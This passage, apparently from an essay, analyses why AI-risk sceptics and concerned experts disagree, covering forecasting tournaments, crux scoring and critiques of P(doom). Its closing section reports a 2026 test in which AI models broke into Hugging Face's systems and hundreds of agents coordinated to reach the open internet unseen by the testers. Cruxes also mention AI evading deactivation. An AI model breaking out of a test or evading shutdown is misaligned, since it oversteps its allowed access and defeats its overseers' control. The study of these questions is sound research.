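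By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, including several about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on four AI benchmarks:

| AI result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
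| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Each ratio in the table is a likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. Their product is about 65, but multiplying them is valid only if the four results are independent. The unexpected success of large language models contributed to all four, so the combined ratio is probably much closer to that of a single result.

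The experts' advantage did not extend to other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple extrapolation of current trends.

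The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would indicate whose long-run forecasts to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The results are a reason to expect faster AI progress than the superforecasters did, but they give little help in choosing between the 3% and 0.38% risk estimates, because someone can correctly predict how quickly AI improves and still misjudge how dangerous it will be.

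### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the two sides still disagreed because they had not argued for long enough, or because the experts had not made the best case for worrying about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues tested these explanations in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given less than a 1% chance of extinction from AI in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 "concerned" participants, as the study calls them, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, recommended many of them.

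Participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. They debated in an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

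| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

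A likelihood ratio shows how far apart the groups remained. The sceptics' final median of 0.12% corresponds to odds of 1 to 832, and the concerned group's 20% to odds of 1 to 4. To move from one to the other, a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of

832 / 4 = 208

In the earlier drug example, where each recovery tripled the odds, five recoveries would be enough. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic's odds rose by a factor of only 1.2.

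### How the study scored cruxes

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their estimates of the long-run risk. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. For each of the most promising, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the long-run risk if it happened.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. The average of the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is the 20% she started from, as Bayes' rule requires.

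A crux is more informative if it is likely to move her estimate a long way. The study measures each possible move on a logarithmic scale:

size of move = new × log(new / old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) / (1 − old))

The crux's value of information is the average of the two moves, again weighted by their probabilities. For Alice, it is about 2% of the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. That percentage is typical of the concerned group's better cruxes.

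A second score measures whether a crux would bring two people together. It defines the disagreement between people with probabilities *p* and *q* as

(p − q) × (log-odds of p − log-odds of q)

and compares its present size with the size expected once they know the answer.

One of the best questions on this score was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can find ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The study works through the result for a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael:

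| | Probability | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | – | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 22% | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it does not | 78% | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The 22% is a compromise between Blake's forecast of 15% and Yael's of 31.5%. The expected gap is about 21.7 points, only one point less than now. Their disagreement falls by 5.35% on the logarithmic measure.

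The effect is small partly because Blake would hardly react to either answer. Yael would react more, but a positive finding would move her further from him. If their views come closer, it will most likely be because nothing happens and Yael worries less.

Sceptics also cannot expect to become much more worried. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance that it will ever rise to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Most of the period up to 2100 also comes after 2030, and the participants may have missed better cruxes.

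The medians for other cruxes show that the groups were waiting for different evidence:

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' probability | Sceptics' risk estimate if yes / if no | Concerned group's probability | Concerned group's risk estimate if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the dangerous abilities | 1% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 5% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 30% | 30% / 17.8% |
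| Superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row need not fit together as one person's would.

Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. Neither group's median participant would change her estimate if the US economy grew by an average of at least 4% a year until 2030. Ten of the 22 participants thought that world economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070 would indicate a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would indicate a lower one, and four saw no connection. Those who saw it as reassuring thought that such an economy would require AI that people could control.

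### Agreement over a thousand years

The two sides were much closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of disasters. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about extinction from AI, the loss of half the human population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

| Period in which one of these outcomes occurs | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
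| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Both groups also expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Sceptics argued that a few important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might decide not to use powerful AI widely.

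So part of the dispute about risk is about speed. But the groups could still disagree about which outcomes make up their similar totals of 30% and 40%, since one might mainly fear extinction and the other a long period of misery. They also disagree about whether AI would kill most people, not just whether it would kill everyone. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%.

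### Which of Aumann's premises failed?

Aumann's theorem does not require people to share their evidence, but the participants shared a great deal of it. They read each other's reasons for weeks, and each side could summarise most of the other's arguments. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Some of the researchers may also have had experience with AI that they could not easily put into words. Even so, missing evidence is unlikely to explain a 200-fold disagreement.

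Ignorance of each other's opinions is an even less likely explanation. If the other premises hold, then under Neeman's limit two people can differ by 20 percentage points only if their posteriors are common *p*-belief for a *p* of 80% or less. People who had written down their estimates and defended them for two months were surely more than 80% certain of what their opponents thought.

A lack of trust may better explain the disagreement. The sceptics' median estimate would stay at 0.1% even if leading AI safety researchers halved theirs. One sceptic explained that those researchers thought very differently from him, so if their reasons did not convince him now, a change in their opinion might not either. Of the cruxes due to be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

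Mistrust explains why the groups did not learn from each other, but not why they reached such different estimates from similar evidence. The theorem's most doubtful premise here is the common prior. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and others died out, as many large mammals did after humans spread across the continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted real examples of dangerous AI.

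These differences concern how the participants expected evidence to relate to the truth, so they are part of the participants' priors, just as opening estimates are. One or both priors may still be unreasonable. Some participants may also have reasoned badly from their priors, and the study could not separate bad reasoning from differences in priors.

### Worldviews and rival explanations

Rosenberg and colleagues describe such differences as fundamental disagreements in worldview that go beyond AI. A reader of the summary objected that the study had not shown this. If the concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments only when AI is the subject, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader suggested that these participants rely on theory because they are predicting a break with the past, and precedent can't support such a prediction. To choose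 between these explanations, researchers would need to see how the same people judge arguments on unrelated subjects.

Social influence could produce the same pattern. People might follow their friends to fit in, or because they trust their friends' judgment and assume that a change of mind reflects new information. The researchers think the second explanation is more likely, but they did not test it.

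Motivated reasoning could also contribute to the disagreement. One commenter argued that people who work on AI safety have more at stake, because if they are right, they may be among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. But superforecasters probably have more at stake than this suggests, because their reputations depend on not being taken in by dramatic stories. The study did not measure either group's motives.

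How participants were chosen affected the results. The researchers chose them for their disagreement, so the size of the gap does not show how far apart experts and forecasters are in general. The sceptics had also put the risk below 1% in a tournament designed to change minds, so the study probably left out forecasters whom the arguments had already persuaded. A group new to the subject might have converged more.

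Scholars in other sciences also seldom give up their original theory after an adversarial collaboration, according to Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025). *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* draws on surveys or interviews with 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. The scholars did often come away with a better idea of when each side's theory held. One said that people do not change their minds much and "just open them a little wider". Another learned that one of his own team's analytical choices had partly caused the conflict.

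Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied to Isch and colleagues, so the record is probably worse than these answers suggest. Those scholars also had an advantage over the AI forecasters, because they could design an experiment together and see the result. The failure of 22 people to agree about the year 2100 is therefore unsurprising, and it is not a sign that people are unusually irrational about AI.

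### What kinds of claims divide the two sides?

Aumann's theorem would not apply to the dispute if the two sides mainly disagreed about values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) looked for the source of the disagreement in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers. The study used language models to break each guest's argument into premises and compare optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones. It then counted "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

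For existential risk, they compared 9,182 pairs of arguments and found that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them.

| Type of claim | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| How causes lead to effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Speakers therefore disagreed about causes and forecasts more often, and about facts and values less often, than their arguments would suggest. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks that many well-behaved AI systems could keep a dangerous one under control. Yampolskiy thinks that AI will learn to modify itself and that humanity would get no second chance after a failure. More generally,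 optimists treat AI as something people design, while pessimists expect it to develop abilities and goals that its makers did not foresee.

In the debate about AI companions, by contrast, about a third of the disagreements were about values, since guests who accepted that a companion reduces loneliness could still disagree about whether the relationship was worth having.

These findings fit the adversarial collaboration well and suggest that the theorem does apply to disagreements about existential risk, but they have limits. Speakers left 42.5% of the value judgments unstated, so the language models had to infer them. Two human reviewers accepted nearly all of a sample of 200 extracted arguments, but this check did not cover how the models classified disagreements. Podcast guests may also give different reasons in public from the ones that convinced them. The abstract of an earlier version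 of *Why They Disagree* stated that existential risk involved no significant disagreement on moral values, a slightly stronger claim than the 11% in the table supports.

### The case against a single number

Some critics think the dispute seems sharper than it is because people express their views as a single probability, often called P(doom). Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a six-sided die with only three sides visible. One has a star and two are blank, so between one and four of the six sides have a star. Someone who guesses from the visible sides would say that the chance of a star is one in three, but that number alone doesn't show how much of the die she hasn't seen.

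Lohn proposes that experts report three numbers adding up to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), their certainty that it won't (N), and their ignorance. The ordinary probability is then

C / (C + N)

With these numbers, people 250 times apart can have equally strong evidence for catastrophe:

| | C | N | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible sceptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
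| Possible concerned participant | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

The two would disagree only about the strength of the case *against* catastrophe. Asking them about that case would be useful, but Lohn made up the figures to show what is possible, and he expects the real groups to disagree about the strength of the case for catastrophe too. The three numbers would not remove the conflict with Aumann's theorem, because the two people still have different probabilities.

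*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay from AI as Normal Technology, reposted in 2026, makes a more basic objection. It argues that a probability has no authority unless a sound method produced it, and that no such method exists for extinction from AI. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, a government would ask for their evidence before acting. The essay accepts that forecasts are valuable on many other questions.

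The tournament's results support part of this objection, since even a good record on short-run questions gave no guidance about the long run. But a government that ignores the estimates still has to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, and its decision will imply some view of the risk. Treating the estimates as rough summaries of people's opinions would be more reasonable than discarding them.

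Forecasters can also estimate the risk of smaller disasters, which people can observe. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which automated forecasters estimate the chance that AI will kill anywhere from a thousand people to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. If AI causes more small disasters than they predict, that would be a reason to distrust their estimates for large ones.

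### Did the incidents of 2026 change anyone's mind?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during a test, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a Bloomberg article on the Greek site Insider.gr (2026), the researchers running the test did not know about the break-in at the time, and hundreds of AI agents had worked together to reach the open internet.

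This is the sort of real-world example that the sceptics of 2023 said would matter to them. It does not by itself answer the question about METR, because breaking into a company does not prove that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. It comes closer to the crux about developers disabling a power-seeking AI, where hacking counts as power-seeking. But that crux also requires the developers to try to disable or destroy the system itself, and ending a test might not meet that requirement.

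The forecasts from 2023 also suggest that neither event would bring the groups close together. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic expected to move to 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The median concerned participant would be at 25%, or 1 to 3, so the sceptic would still need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 33 to reach the same probability. If developers tried to disable a power-seeking AI, the median sceptic would move only to 0.2%.

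Public statements since July show more alarm, mainly among people who were already worried. In September, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%. But the timing of his estimate is not evidence that the incident raised it, and the concerned group's median was already 20% in 2023, although for a longer period. On the other side, Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* (2026) treats the attack as a glimpse of what people fear, but calls the risk of extinction "completely unquantifiable".

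Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that by November some sceptical observers had partly changed their minds. It also quotes Paul Christiano, one of the five researchers named in the crux about halving their estimates. He saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. That makes him less likely to halve his estimate by 2030.

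But Mother Jones attributes the new alarm mostly to a report that METR published on 5 November, not to the July attack. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in earlier years. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust people who have seen it. The report is about the speed of progress, and someone who now expects dangerous AI sooner need not think it more likely to cause a catastrophe by 2100.

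Before-and-after surveys would be better evidence than public statements. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in the spring about the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity, so those answers could be the baseline for a later survey. The institute could also resurvey the 22 participants from 2023. They recorded how much certain events would change their estimates, so their new estimates would show whether they update as they said they would.
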